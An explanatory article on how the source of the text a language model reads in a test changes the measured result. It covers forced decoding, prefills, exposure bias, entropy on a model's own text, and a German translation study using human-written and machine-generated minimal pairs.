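# Human-written and model-written text in language model tests: how the source of the text changes the measured result

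## What a language model reads when it is tested

A language model is a computer system that predicts how a text continues. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, and modern translation systems are language models that also take the source sentence as input. Researchers test these models for grammar, knowledge, reasoning and safety, and many of the tests use human-written text, such as a reference translation, the opening of an article or a recorded conversation. In use, a model mostly continues text that it wrote itself. Human-written and model-written text differ statistically, so a test can show a fault that doesn't appear in use, or miss one that does. Judging such a test requires knowing what text the model was continuing at each step and what the tester measured there.

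### Tokens, probabilities and scores

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but other languages often need more tokens per word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, based on its context, which is all the text it has read so far, including its own earlier output. In the textbook's example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is added to the context, the model computes new probabilities and gives "the" 0.77.

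The same numbers can be used to score any text, even text the model would never have produced. For example, in the continuation "all the fish", the model might give "fish" a probability of 0.20 after "all the".

| Token | Text before it | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | So long and thanks for | 0.44 | −0.82 |
| the | So long and thanks for all | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| fish | So long and thanks for all the | 0.20 | −1.61 |

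The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the three, about 0.068. Products of hundreds of such numbers become too small to handle comfortably, so testers add logarithms instead. The sum here is −2.69, and scores closer to zero mean more probable text. For a context *x* and a continuation *y* of *m* tokens, the general form is:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

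Every extra token adds another negative number, so the sum tends to favour short texts. The one-token continuation "that" scores −2.53 and beats "all the fish". If the tester divides each sum by the number of tokens, "all the fish" averages −0.90 per token and beats "that", which stays at −2.53. Neither method is correct in general. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021) gives the sum as the established score for a sentence from an ordinary language model and uses the average for translations. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists further options. One is to divide by length in bytes, which removes the dependence on how a model splits text into tokens. Another is to subtract the score that the same answer gets without the question. Perplexity, another common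 measure, is the average with its sign reversed and the logarithm undone. For "all the fish" it is about 2.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among two or three tokens.

Scoring a text is faster than writing a new one. The whole text already exists, so the model can compute its predictions at all positions in a single pass, whereas writing takes one step per token.

### Free generation and forced decoding

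In free generation the model writes the whole output, so each token follows tokens the model wrote earlier. A decoding rule chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so after "So long and thanks for" it writes "all", and after that "the". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and would write "your" about 15 times in a hundred. The output therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as on the model, and Biderman and colleagues advise testers to report those settings.

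Forced decoding makes the model follow a given text up to some point. Suppose a person wrote "So long and thanks for your help", and a tester runs the model over that sentence. At the fifth gap, the model's most probable next token is still "all". The tester records the 0.15 probability for "your" and adds "your" to the context in place of "all". The model then predicts what follows "thanks for your". If "help" is now the most probable token, a tester who counts matches position by position will mark "your" wrong and "help" right, even though greedy decoding would never have reached the context in which the model predicted "help".

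Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar setup, the Shannon game, in which a player guesses a passage word by word and is told the correct word after every guess. A wrong guess affects only that word, because the next guess starts from the correct text again. A model in free generation is not given the correct word after each guess.

Forced decoding shows what the model would write only if every token of the given text is the model's top choice at its position. Greedy decoding would then reproduce the text exactly, and Biderman and colleagues use this fact to check for exact matches. After the first mismatch, this guarantee no longer holds, because the model's later predictions continue a text that differs from the one it would have written.

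In training, the same procedure is called teacher forcing. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes how the correct text so far replaces the model's own output, which therefore never enters the loss that training reduces. The harm that may result from learning only on such contexts is called exposure bias. Writers on evaluation also use the term "teacher forcing". *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), which concerns models whose stored facts researchers have altered, uses it for a test that appends the correct answer to the question and reads the predictions for all answer tokens in one pass.

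### Where human-written text enters a test

A mismatch between testing and use arises when a test puts text the model didn't write where the model's own output would be. A user's question doesn't create this mismatch, because people also write the questions when the model is in use. The mismatch can occur in four places.

The most familiar kind of text a model reads in a test is the target, a finished text that the tester supplies for the model to score. Multiple-choice tests often work this way. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of higher-level mathematics questions with three options each, takes the option with the highest length-normalised score as the model's answer, but only for models whose weights are public. For closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see, it uses generated answers instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that scoring is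 more common for models trained only on raw text, which do not yet reliably answer in a question-and-answer format, and that comparing generated answers with the correct one is standard after further training.

A reference is a correct target text, either written by a person (a human-written reference) or generated by a model (a machine-generated reference). Many tests pair the reference with a damaged copy to form a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one respect, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Contrastive evaluation checks whether the model gives the correct text the higher probability, and the model's accuracy is the share of pairs on which it does. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) built a large collection of English minimal pairs to test grammar. Definitions of a minimal pair vary in strictness. *Holistic Evaluation of Language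 Models* (2022) requires the two texts to differ in a single token, while the pairs of Vamvas and Sennrich include translations that lack an entire clause.

Tokens before the point where the two versions differ add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Tokens after it do not, because the model predicts them from two different beginnings. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) uses the sentence "It could get tangled in your hair", said of a bat. The German word for bat is feminine, so the translation must open with "Sie"; the faulty variants open with "Er" or "Es" and are otherwise identical. Because the pronoun comes first, the score of every later word depends on it.

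The tester may supply only the beginning of a text, such as the first half of a translation, and let the model generate the rest freely. The measured words are then the model's own, but they follow a beginning it might never have produced itself. This matches how some products are used. In an interactive translation tool, a human translator types the first few words and the system continues from them.

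In conversations and long tasks, each new turn builds on earlier ones, so the source of those earlier turns can also affect the result. *CONFETTI* (2025) tests assistants that call software functions during a dialogue. The tester shows the model the recorded dialogue up to some turn and scores the model's next turn. The tester then continues with the recorded turn in the context, whatever the model wrote. Results of function calls also come from the record. This is forced decoding applied to turns instead of tokens, so a mistake at one turn cannot affect the next.

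Finally, a tester can insert text as if the model had already written it, which is called a prefill. A chat model receives the conversation as one long sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. These markers can label a turn as the model's whether or not the model generated it. In an example from *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page by Claude's developer, Anthropic, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The programmer supplies the start of the reply, which names green and breaks off after "because", and Claude continues from there. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three locations for a prefill: the written reasoning that precedes an answer, the first words of the answer, and a complete earlier turn. The second is also a forced beginning and the third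 is also conversation history, but prefilling is distinct because the text is attributed to the model. Safety testers usually use prefills to see what the model does once it appears to have said or done something already.

Outside testers cannot always choose the text a model reads. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefilled assistant messages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a prefill returns an error. A request that changes an earlier message and then sends back the reasoning that followed it also returns an error by default. Because of such limits and hidden probabilities, some tests in the research literature are now open only to a model's developer or to people working on models with public weights.

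### On-policy and off-policy text

Researchers sort all this material with a pair of terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its actions. A policy is the rule by which such a system chooses what to do; for a language model it is the set of probabilities from which the next token comes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of training methods, calls learning on-policy when the model learns from texts sampled from its current version, and off-policy when the texts come from elsewhere. (Online and offline, which sound similar, concern whether fresh interaction continues during training or the data are fixed.)

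In testing, on-policy text is text that the tested model generates in the test situation. Off-policy text comes from any other source and is put where the model's own output would go. Human-written references are therefore off-policy, but so are another model's output and an answer from the tested model that a tester then edited. Knowing that a machine wrote a test item is at best part of what is needed to classify it, because the distinction depends on whether the tested model would have produced that text in that situation.

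*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) puts a limit on how far the choice can matter. Let *R*<sub>gen</sub> be the model's average loss (a number for how bad a response is) on responses it generates, and *R*<sub>disc</sub> its average loss on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. Then:

$$|R_{\text{gen}} - R_{\text{disc}}| \le 2\,L_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here *L*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible loss, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the model's distribution of responses *P* differs from the distribution *Q* behind the fixed set. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they share no responses. If the distance is small, the two kinds of test must give nearly the same result. If it is large, the results can differ but don't have to. Small differences at each token accumulate over a long text, so the guarantee is often too loose to be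 useful.

### Three questions a tester may be asking

Whether off-policy text spoils a test depends on what the tester wants to know. Testers often want to know what the model will write in use, such as how often a translation system drops a negation or an assistant invents a source. The direct way to measure this is to let the model generate text freely, with the decoding settings and kinds of context it will have in use.

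A linguist may care more about which of two texts the model ranks as more probable. Contrastive evaluation measures this ranking, which does not by itself establish what the model would write. Müller and colleagues stress that a system may score the reference above the faulty variant and still produce an entirely different translation. In the opening example, the model ranks "your" above "that", but greedy decoding produces neither. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) offers two ways to score such comparisons. One gives more weight to verbs to which the model assigns higher probability in a sentence, to reflect its probable behaviour. The other counts all verbs alike, to probe whether its grammar extends to arbitrary words.

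A test can also measure how a model copes with unusual text, such as a clumsy half-sentence from a human translator or a conversation history that another system wrote. Such a test needs improbable contexts, so Vamvas and Sennrich, who otherwise recommend machine-generated references, still see a use for human-written pairs.

A good or bad result on one of these questions does not necessarily carry over to another. A model can rank every minimal pair correctly and still write bad translations, because the pairs don't include its usual errors. It can also do badly on a strange human sentence that it would never have written. That weakness matters in an interactive translation tool, where the model may have to continue a user's text, but it may not matter in a product that translates whole documents unaided.

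## Why the source of the text changes the result

A test score is an average over the contexts in the test. Replacing a model's own contexts with human-written ones can change that average only as far as the two sets of contexts differ. The total variation distance measures this difference. Let *P* be the distribution of contexts in the model's own writing and *Q* the distribution of contexts in the test. Then

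$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}|P(c)-Q(c)|$$

where the sum runs over every possible context *c*. The distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one group of contexts. If 30% of a model's own contexts contain a repeated sentence and only 2% of the human-written ones do, the distance is at least 0.28. For any score *s* between 0 and 1, the average over the model's own contexts and the average over the test's contexts obey

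$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{P}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[s]\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The averages differ most when the model scores 1 on every context that is more common in *P* and 0 on every context that is more common in *Q*, and the difference then equals the distance. The bound in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* is twice as large because its proof also allows for losses below zero. The extra factor is unnecessary for a score between 0 and 1.

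An invented example shows how the bound works. Suppose contexts come in three kinds, with these shares:

| Kind of context | Human-written | Model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 69% | 85% |
| Unusual but sound wording | 30% | 5% |
| Wording with a mistake in it | 1% | 10% |

The shares differ by 16, 25 and 9 points, and half the sum is 25. If accuracy depends only on the kind of context, the two tests can therefore disagree by at most 25 points. The size and direction of the actual disagreement depend on how well the model copes with each kind:

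| Accuracy after plain, unusual and mistaken wording | Human-written contexts | Model's own contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 80% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 99%, 93%, 99% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| 99%, 93%, 80% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

A model that predicts well after unusual wording but poorly after a mistake performs better in a test on human-written text than in use. A model with the opposite weakness performs worse in the test, because it assigns the human text a low probability and predicts less well after it, even though the text contains no mistakes. The test can then produce a false positive, meaning that it shows a fault that doesn't occur when the model generates text freely. A model with both weaknesses gets nearly the same score with human-written and model-written context, so similar scores don't prove that the two kinds of context are interchangeable.

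### How small errors accumulate

A mistake stays in the context for the rest of the text, so contexts with mistakes become more common as a text grows. Researchers first worked out the consequences in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded decisions. A driving program that learns from a careful driver seldom sees the car near the edge of the road, and after a small drift it has little to copy. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, and borrow its error bound. Let *ε* be the average error per step along the expert's path and *T* the number of steps. The total error *R* along the learner's own path then satisfies

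$$T\varepsilon \le R \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The upper limit grows with the square of the length because the learner can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, with probability about *ε* at each, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. The lower limit assumes that mistakes have no later effect. This limit fails for a model that predicts better on its own text than on human text.

Now suppose a model errs at 1% of steps while its context is clean and at 20% of steps after any earlier error. (The jump is an invented size for what researchers call self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its context shows errors in its earlier turns.) If a tester forces clean contexts, the error rate stays at 1% and the model scores 99% at any length. In free generation, the context before step *t* is still clean with probability 0.99<sup>*t*−1</sup>, so the chance of an error at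 that step is

$$0.20 - 0.19 \times 0.99^{\,t-1}$$

The model's chance of making an error is 1% at the first step, about 8% at step 50 and 13% at step 100. Over 100 steps it makes about eight errors, so its accuracy is 92%.

| Steps | Expected errors, forced clean contexts | Expected errors, own contexts | Accuracy on own contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 98.2% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 95.0% |
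| 100 | 1 | 8.0 | 92.0% |
| 200 | 2 | 23.5 | 88.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 181 | 81.9% |

Doubling the length from 50 to 100 steps roughly triples the number of errors. In very long texts, the number of errors grows steadily again, because nearly every context already contains an error and the error rate cannot rise above 20%. By step 100, 63% of the model's own contexts contain an error, and none of the forced contexts do. The total variation distance between the two distributions of contexts is therefore at least 0.63, although the accuracies differ by only 12 percentage points.

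The chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 37% in both tests, because the contexts are identical until the first error. A tester who counts only flawless outputs therefore gets the same result even if the test supplies an error-free context at every step. The gap between 99% and 92% comes entirely from the steps after the first error.

The example also assumes that the model never recovers. If the model has a 20% chance of returning to the 1% error rate at each step after an error, its accuracy over 100 steps is about 98% and hardly falls in longer texts. Recovery also matters for a popular argument that long outputs must fail. The argument assumes that every token has the same independent error probability *e*, so a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the independence assumption and points to evidence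 that error rates fall at certain points in a text.

A common remedy in imitation learning is to let the learner act and have the expert label the situations it reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). A tester can do the equivalent by using contexts generated by the model under test.

### The dispute over exposure bias

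Since about 2015, researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias affects language models in practice. Early papers predicted that errors would accumulate and proposed new training methods. In scheduled sampling, for example, the trainer randomly replaces some of the correct tokens in the context with the model's own predictions. For several years, few people measured exposure bias directly.

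In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested for exposure bias by changing who wrote the beginning of a text. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on Wikipedia articles. Each trial started with 20 tokens from an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens from either the same article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more by sampling. The researchers compared the results with real articles using automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with human text. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have scored much higher after human-written beginnings. Those beginnings improved the scores by about 1% or less, and the gain didn't grow with their length.

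Human raters also scored the continuations about 1% higher in quality after human beginnings than after model-written ones, and about 3% higher in consistency with the preceding text. The consistency figure may exaggerate the effect, since a continuation has less to be consistent with when the beginning is poor. When He and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens in the human beginnings with random ones, BLEU fell by about 10%. Shuffling the words lowered it by 6% to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps ordinary errors from accumulating.

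BLEU can fail to detect that a fluent continuation doesn't fit the preceding text, so the researchers also compared next-word predictions directly. This comparison requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for human writing. The researchers therefore used one trained model in place of the human writer and trained a smaller model on its output. Compared with its predictions after the "human" text, the smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the true probabilities after its own text and nearly 90% further after shuffled text.

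*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) questioned whether training on human contexts causes exposure bias. Scoring a human text means predicting each token from the human text before it, so training a model to give such texts a high probability requires human contexts, as in teacher forcing. A model that learned the human distribution perfectly would also write like a human, so its own contexts would do no harm. In Schmidt's view, exposure bias is a failure to generalise from the training sentences to other good sentences, by some standard that the probability of test sentences doesn't capture.

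Schmidt tested this idea on small recurrent networks, an older design, using a million sentences from books. An ordinary language model had an average negative log probability of 53.01 on unseen human sentences, where lower is better. Scheduled sampling reduced this to 52.90, and Schmidt's own method reduced it to 52.87. Mixing the model's predictions into training therefore helped it generalise slightly. But Schmidt scored only human sentences, so the experiment could not detect errors that build up in a model's own writing.

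Arora and colleagues measured this build-up of error. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, extend 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50 tokens to as many as 512. A copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia stood in for the human writer. At each step, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, once along human text and once along GPT-2's own text. The excess error is the percentage by which the total difference along GPT-2's text exceeds the total along human text.

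| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable partial texts) | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy decoding | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The accumulated error grew faster than the length of the text, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. The shape of the curve fits the theory, but the error is far below the worst case. At 500 tokens, the upper limit is 500 times the error found along human text, and GPT-2 reached about 1.7 times. Some of the excess may also come from the stand-in, which is itself a language model and was unlikely to predict well after GPT-2's repetitive output.

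GPT-2's log perplexity on human text correlated almost perfectly with its error per step on human text (0.9997), but only at 0.40 with its error per step in free generation. Perplexity on human text was therefore a poor predictor of how large GPT-2's errors would be when it generated text freely.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. He and colleagues looked at 20 tokens after a fairly short beginning, while Arora and colleagues followed texts for hundreds of tokens, which gives errors more time to build up. Arora's largest figures come from greedy decoding and beam search, which often made GPT-2 repeat itself, while He and colleagues used sampling. But decoding can't be the whole explanation, because plain sampling still gave GPT-2 an excess of 39%. Arora's error measure also has no maximum, so a few tokens to which GPT-2 assigns almost no probability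 can add a great deal to the total. The distances in He and colleagues' prediction test do have a maximum. Their model had also trained on Wikipedia articles like those in the test, whereas the GPT-2 that Arora and colleagues tested lacked the extra Wikipedia training of its stand-in. Schmidt's argument concerns the cause of the problem and is compatible with either result.

Later theory suggests that whether errors grow with the length of the text also depends on how well a model can represent the text it learns from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training on recorded examples need not make errors grow with length if it uses the usual logarithmic loss, the model can exactly represent the expert that produced the examples, and both the total score and the complexity of the set of possible models are limited. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues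 (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that the model can represent the expert exactly. They construct cases in which a good model is available but standard training produces one whose error grows with the length of the text.

One of their examples of a model that cannot fully represent its source is a small "student" model trained to imitate a larger one. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studied such a student, which handled both images and text, and found that the gap between its accumulated error on its own text and on the reference text widened as the text got longer. Work on student models, such as *DistillLens* (2026), still uses a version of Arora's excess error as a measure.

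Declining quality in long outputs is not enough to establish exposure bias. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with one adjustable number that must fit two kinds of text. In the common kind, every token is a coin flip. In the rare kind, which makes up one text in *H* when texts are *H* tokens long, every token is a 1. Training penalizes a poor fit lightly per token in the common texts and heavily in the rare ones, so the model fits the rare texts and distorts the common ones. The distortion adds up over a long text, but each token is independent of those before it, so it makes no difference who wrote the earlier tokens. To isolate exposure bias, a tester has to compare the same model on human-written and model-written context, as He and Arora did. Jiang and colleagues still describe the practical importance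 of exposure bias as debated.

### How improbable human prose is for a model

The difference between human and model text is easier to measure than its consequences. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 models on short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. Each model read a story up to some point, sampled a continuation with as many tokens as the author's next sentence, and then scored both. The author's sentence had a negative log probability 2.03 to 3.9 times as high as the model's continuation, depending on the model and the collection. At a ratio of 3, a model might give its own words a typical probability of 37% and the author's words 5%. If the model wrote just as these writers do, the ratio would be about 1.

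Training a model to answer users often widened the gap. On the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio for Gemma-3-4B was 2.21 in the base version, trained only on raw text, and 3.90 in the instruct version, trained further as an assistant. For OLMo-3-7B it rose from 2.20 to 3.30, but for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B it hardly changed. In a separate comparison with eight instruct models, the ratio was similar for essays (3.07), news (3.31) and creative writing (3.11).

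A model tends to assign high probability to its own samples. This complicates Sui's main claim, which is about creativity, so Sui relies more on measures that subtract the probability a word has without the story, and checks the results with a separate scoring model. Someone building a test has less reason to remove this advantage, because the test compares the probability the tested model assigns to the reference with the probability it assigns to what it would write itself. The exact ratios are less certain because Sui's software returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Sui had to estimate the rest.

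### How predictions change on a model's own text

Text that a model finds improbable also affects what it predicts next. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this effect through entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when two tokens each have half. For chat-trained models, G. and Lindsey report entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text.

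Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. This contrast, the largest in the study, doesn't isolate the effect of the text's source, because the web pages lacked the chat format's turn markers and also differed from the chat answers in subject and style.

A more controlled experiment used answers to the same 20 questions from Llama and four other chat models. Llama read every answer as its own turn, as the user's turn and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was widest when the answers appeared as its own turn. Llama might write unusually predictable text, so G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Text from another model is therefore not equivalent to the tested model's own, even when both models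 answer the same questions.

The base version of Llama gave almost the same result on its chat version's answers as on other models' answers. Before chat training, OLMo-3-32B also showed essentially no effect on its own text. That fits the small effect He and colleagues found in a model trained only on raw text, although entropy and quality are different measures. Schmidt and Arora also worked with models that had no chat training, so the older dispute may have little relevance to current assistants.

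Among chat models the effect grew with size. It was practically absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3-32B, G. and Lindsey could follow it through the stages of training:

| Stage | Entropy on own text compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Raw text only | No clear difference |
| Imitating example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
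| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in all three formats |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower in all three formats, by a wider margin |

Models treat their own text differently before reinforcement learning, in stages that train on off-policy text, so the effect doesn't require on-policy training.

Part of the explanation is surprise, the negative log probability that a model gave to the token it has just read. G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one of several possible next tokens and recorded how the entropy changed from *H* to *H*′. With *S* for the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

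$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero. The slope *a* was similar for the base model and the chat model, and a token more surprising than expected pushed the entropy up in every setting. The constant *β* was close to zero on web text for both models, but strongly negative when the chat model used its chat format. There the entropy fell even when the new token was exactly as surprising as expected.

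To test whether surprise causes the change, G. and Lindsey altered the model's internal activity without changing the text. Pushing the activity toward the pattern that normally accompanies a surprising token raised the entropy, and pushing it toward the pattern for an unsurprising token lowered it. A similar push along the pattern that tracks entropy had almost no effect. Sui's ratios imply that human prose contains many more surprising tokens than a model's own prose, so human-written contexts should tend to raise a chat model's entropy. Neither paper tests both steps together on human and model text in the same format.

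The effect can persist when the model resumes writing. In eight pairs of prompts, G. and Lindsey inserted an opening such as "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis, or after a request to think of any food. In all eight pairs, the chat model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the second request. They attribute this to a conflict between the inserted opening and a topic the model had already settled on. When asked, the model could often report that someone had inserted the opening. The second request is also vaguer, but that alone doesn't explain the result, because the base model showed the reverse pattern.

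Higher entropy makes sampled text more varied, but not necessarily worse, and greedy decoding may choose the same token as before. G. and Lindsey didn't count errors, so their results show that the source of a context changes a chat model's predictions, but not how many errors result. They also used simple prompts and models much weaker than the strongest available. They leave open what happens in long tasks, where a model's own text alternates with documents and the output of software tools.

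## How ranking human-written sentence pairs can report false errors

To count false errors, a tester needs a fault that the model practically never commits, because any such fault the test reports is then a false error. Vamvas and Sennrich used this idea in an experiment on English–German translation, presented in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks. They tested translation systems for two faults they had no reason to expect and two that earlier researchers had found in real translations. They then repeated the tests with machine-generated references.

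### Unlikely and likely faults

One unlikely fault is vague language. In spoken German, "Ding" ("thing") often stands in for a noun, and the test checks whether translation systems use it the same way. Vamvas and Sennrich made the faulty sentences by replacing a random noun in each correct translation with "Ding". In one, the Prague stock market falls "gegen Ding" ("towards thing") instead of towards the close of trading.

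The other unlikely fault is hypercorrection, a mistake people make when they try too hard to sound correct. Prepositions such as "seit" ("since") take the dative case in standard German, but some speakers use the genitive, saying "seit des Tags" instead of "seit dem Tag" ("since the day"). Both faults have social and cognitive causes in people that don't apply to a translation system, and both are rare in the training data. Vamvas and Sennrich also found that both are very rare in actual machine translations, whatever the quality of the system.

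The two likely faults change what the translation says. One is dropping the negation prefix "un-", which turns "unerwartet" ("unexpectedly") into "erwartet" ("expected"). The other is leaving out a whole clause.

Vamvas and Sennrich trained three large translation models from different random seeds, each with about 270 million parameters, on 42.9 million sentence pairs. They then used sequence-level distillation, training a small model with 51 million parameters on each large model's translations instead of the human ones, so the small models never trained on human-written German. The small models translated nearly as well as the large ones, with BLEU scores of 35.7 against 37.3.

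### How far a test sentence is from the model's own

To compare the two kinds of reference, Vamvas and Sennrich needed a measure of how far a test sentence is from what the model would write. They let the system translate the source sentence freely and compared the score of its translation with the score of the test pair. Let *s* be the average log probability per token, *ŷ* the system's own translation, *y*<sup>+</sup> the correct member of the pair and *y*<sup>−</sup> the faulty one. The distributional discrepancy of a test with *n* items is

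$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s(\hat{y}_i)-\max\big(s(y_i^{+}),\,s(y_i^{-})\big)\Big]$$

The formula uses the higher-scoring sentence in each pair, even if it is the faulty one. A discrepancy of 0 usually means that the system would have written that sentence itself.

In one example, a distilled model translates "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment." The human and machine translations use different words for "committee" and "appointment". The last column shows each score as a typical probability per token.

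| Sentence | Score | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own: Gestern Abend wollte der Ausschuss über die Ernennung abstimmen | −0.09 | 91% |
| Human pair, correct: … das Gremium über die Personalie … | −3.61 | 3% |
| Human pair, faulty: … das Gremium über die Ding … | −2.34 | 10% |
| Machine pair, correct: … der Ausschuss über die Ernennung … | −0.09 | 91% |
| Machine pair, faulty: … der Ausschuss über die Ding … | −1.25 | 29% |

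With the human pair, the model gives the faulty sentence the higher score, so the test records a tendency to write "Ding". The discrepancy is −0.09 − (−2.34) = 2.25. "Personalie" is a good word for a staffing decision, but the model gives it so little probability that even the ungrammatical "die Ding" scores higher, though the model would have written neither. With the machine pair, the correct sentence is word for word the model's own translation. The discrepancy is 0, and the model passes. The correct human sentence scores far below even the faulty machine sentence.

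### Results with both kinds of reference

The whole test sets followed the same pattern. With human-written references, the discrepancy was 1.2 to 1.3 for the large models and 2.5 to 2.8 for the distilled ones. With machine-generated references, it was 0.3 or 0.4 for the large models and 0.7 to 1.1 for the distilled ones. The next table gives each system's accuracy in per cent. It includes a stronger system from Vamvas and Sennrich's appendix, a then state-of-the-art ensemble that combines the predictions of several models.

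| Fault | Large, human | Large, machine | Distilled, human | Distilled, machine | Ensemble, human | Ensemble, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun (unlikely) | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Wrong genitive (unlikely) | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Lost "un-" (likely) | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Omitted clause (likely) | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 | 78.1 | 87.1 |

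Distilled models preferred a wrong genitive in 8.8% of the human-written pairs but only 0.4% of the machine-generated ones. They preferred "Ding" in 5.3% of the human-written pairs and 1.3% of the machine-generated ones. Someone who saw only the human-written tests could therefore overestimate how often the models make these errors. Using a better system does not always avoid the problem. The ensemble did slightly worse than the large single models on the human-written genitive pairs, although it made no errors on the machine-generated ones.

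The human-written pairs also exaggerated the difference between systems. On lost prefixes, the distilled models were 15.7 points behind their teachers with human references and 2.8 points behind with machine references. A developer checking whether distillation had made a model worse at handling negation would get very different answers from the two sets of references.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested four further faults: wrong agreement within a noun phrase, wrong agreement between subject and verb, loss of the negation word "kein", and loss of the negation word "nicht". The distilled models scored 87.9% to 94.4% with human references and 97.9% to 99.8% with machine references.

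### Why some of the remaining failures are probably real

The unlikely faults serve as a control. With machine-generated references, the large and distilled models still failed on 0.1% to 1.3% of the pairs for those faults, which roughly indicates how many false errors remain. They failed on 3.3% to 6.1% of the pairs with a lost prefix and on 12% to 14% of those with an omitted clause, more than false errors at the control's rate would explain. Earlier studies had also found both faults in translations that systems wrote freely. Failures on lost prefixes fall as the systems improve, from 6.1% for the distilled models to 3.3% for the large ones and none for the ensemble, as one would expect of a real weakness. However, the lost-prefix test has only 180 machine-generated pairs, so 6.1% is about eleven of them.

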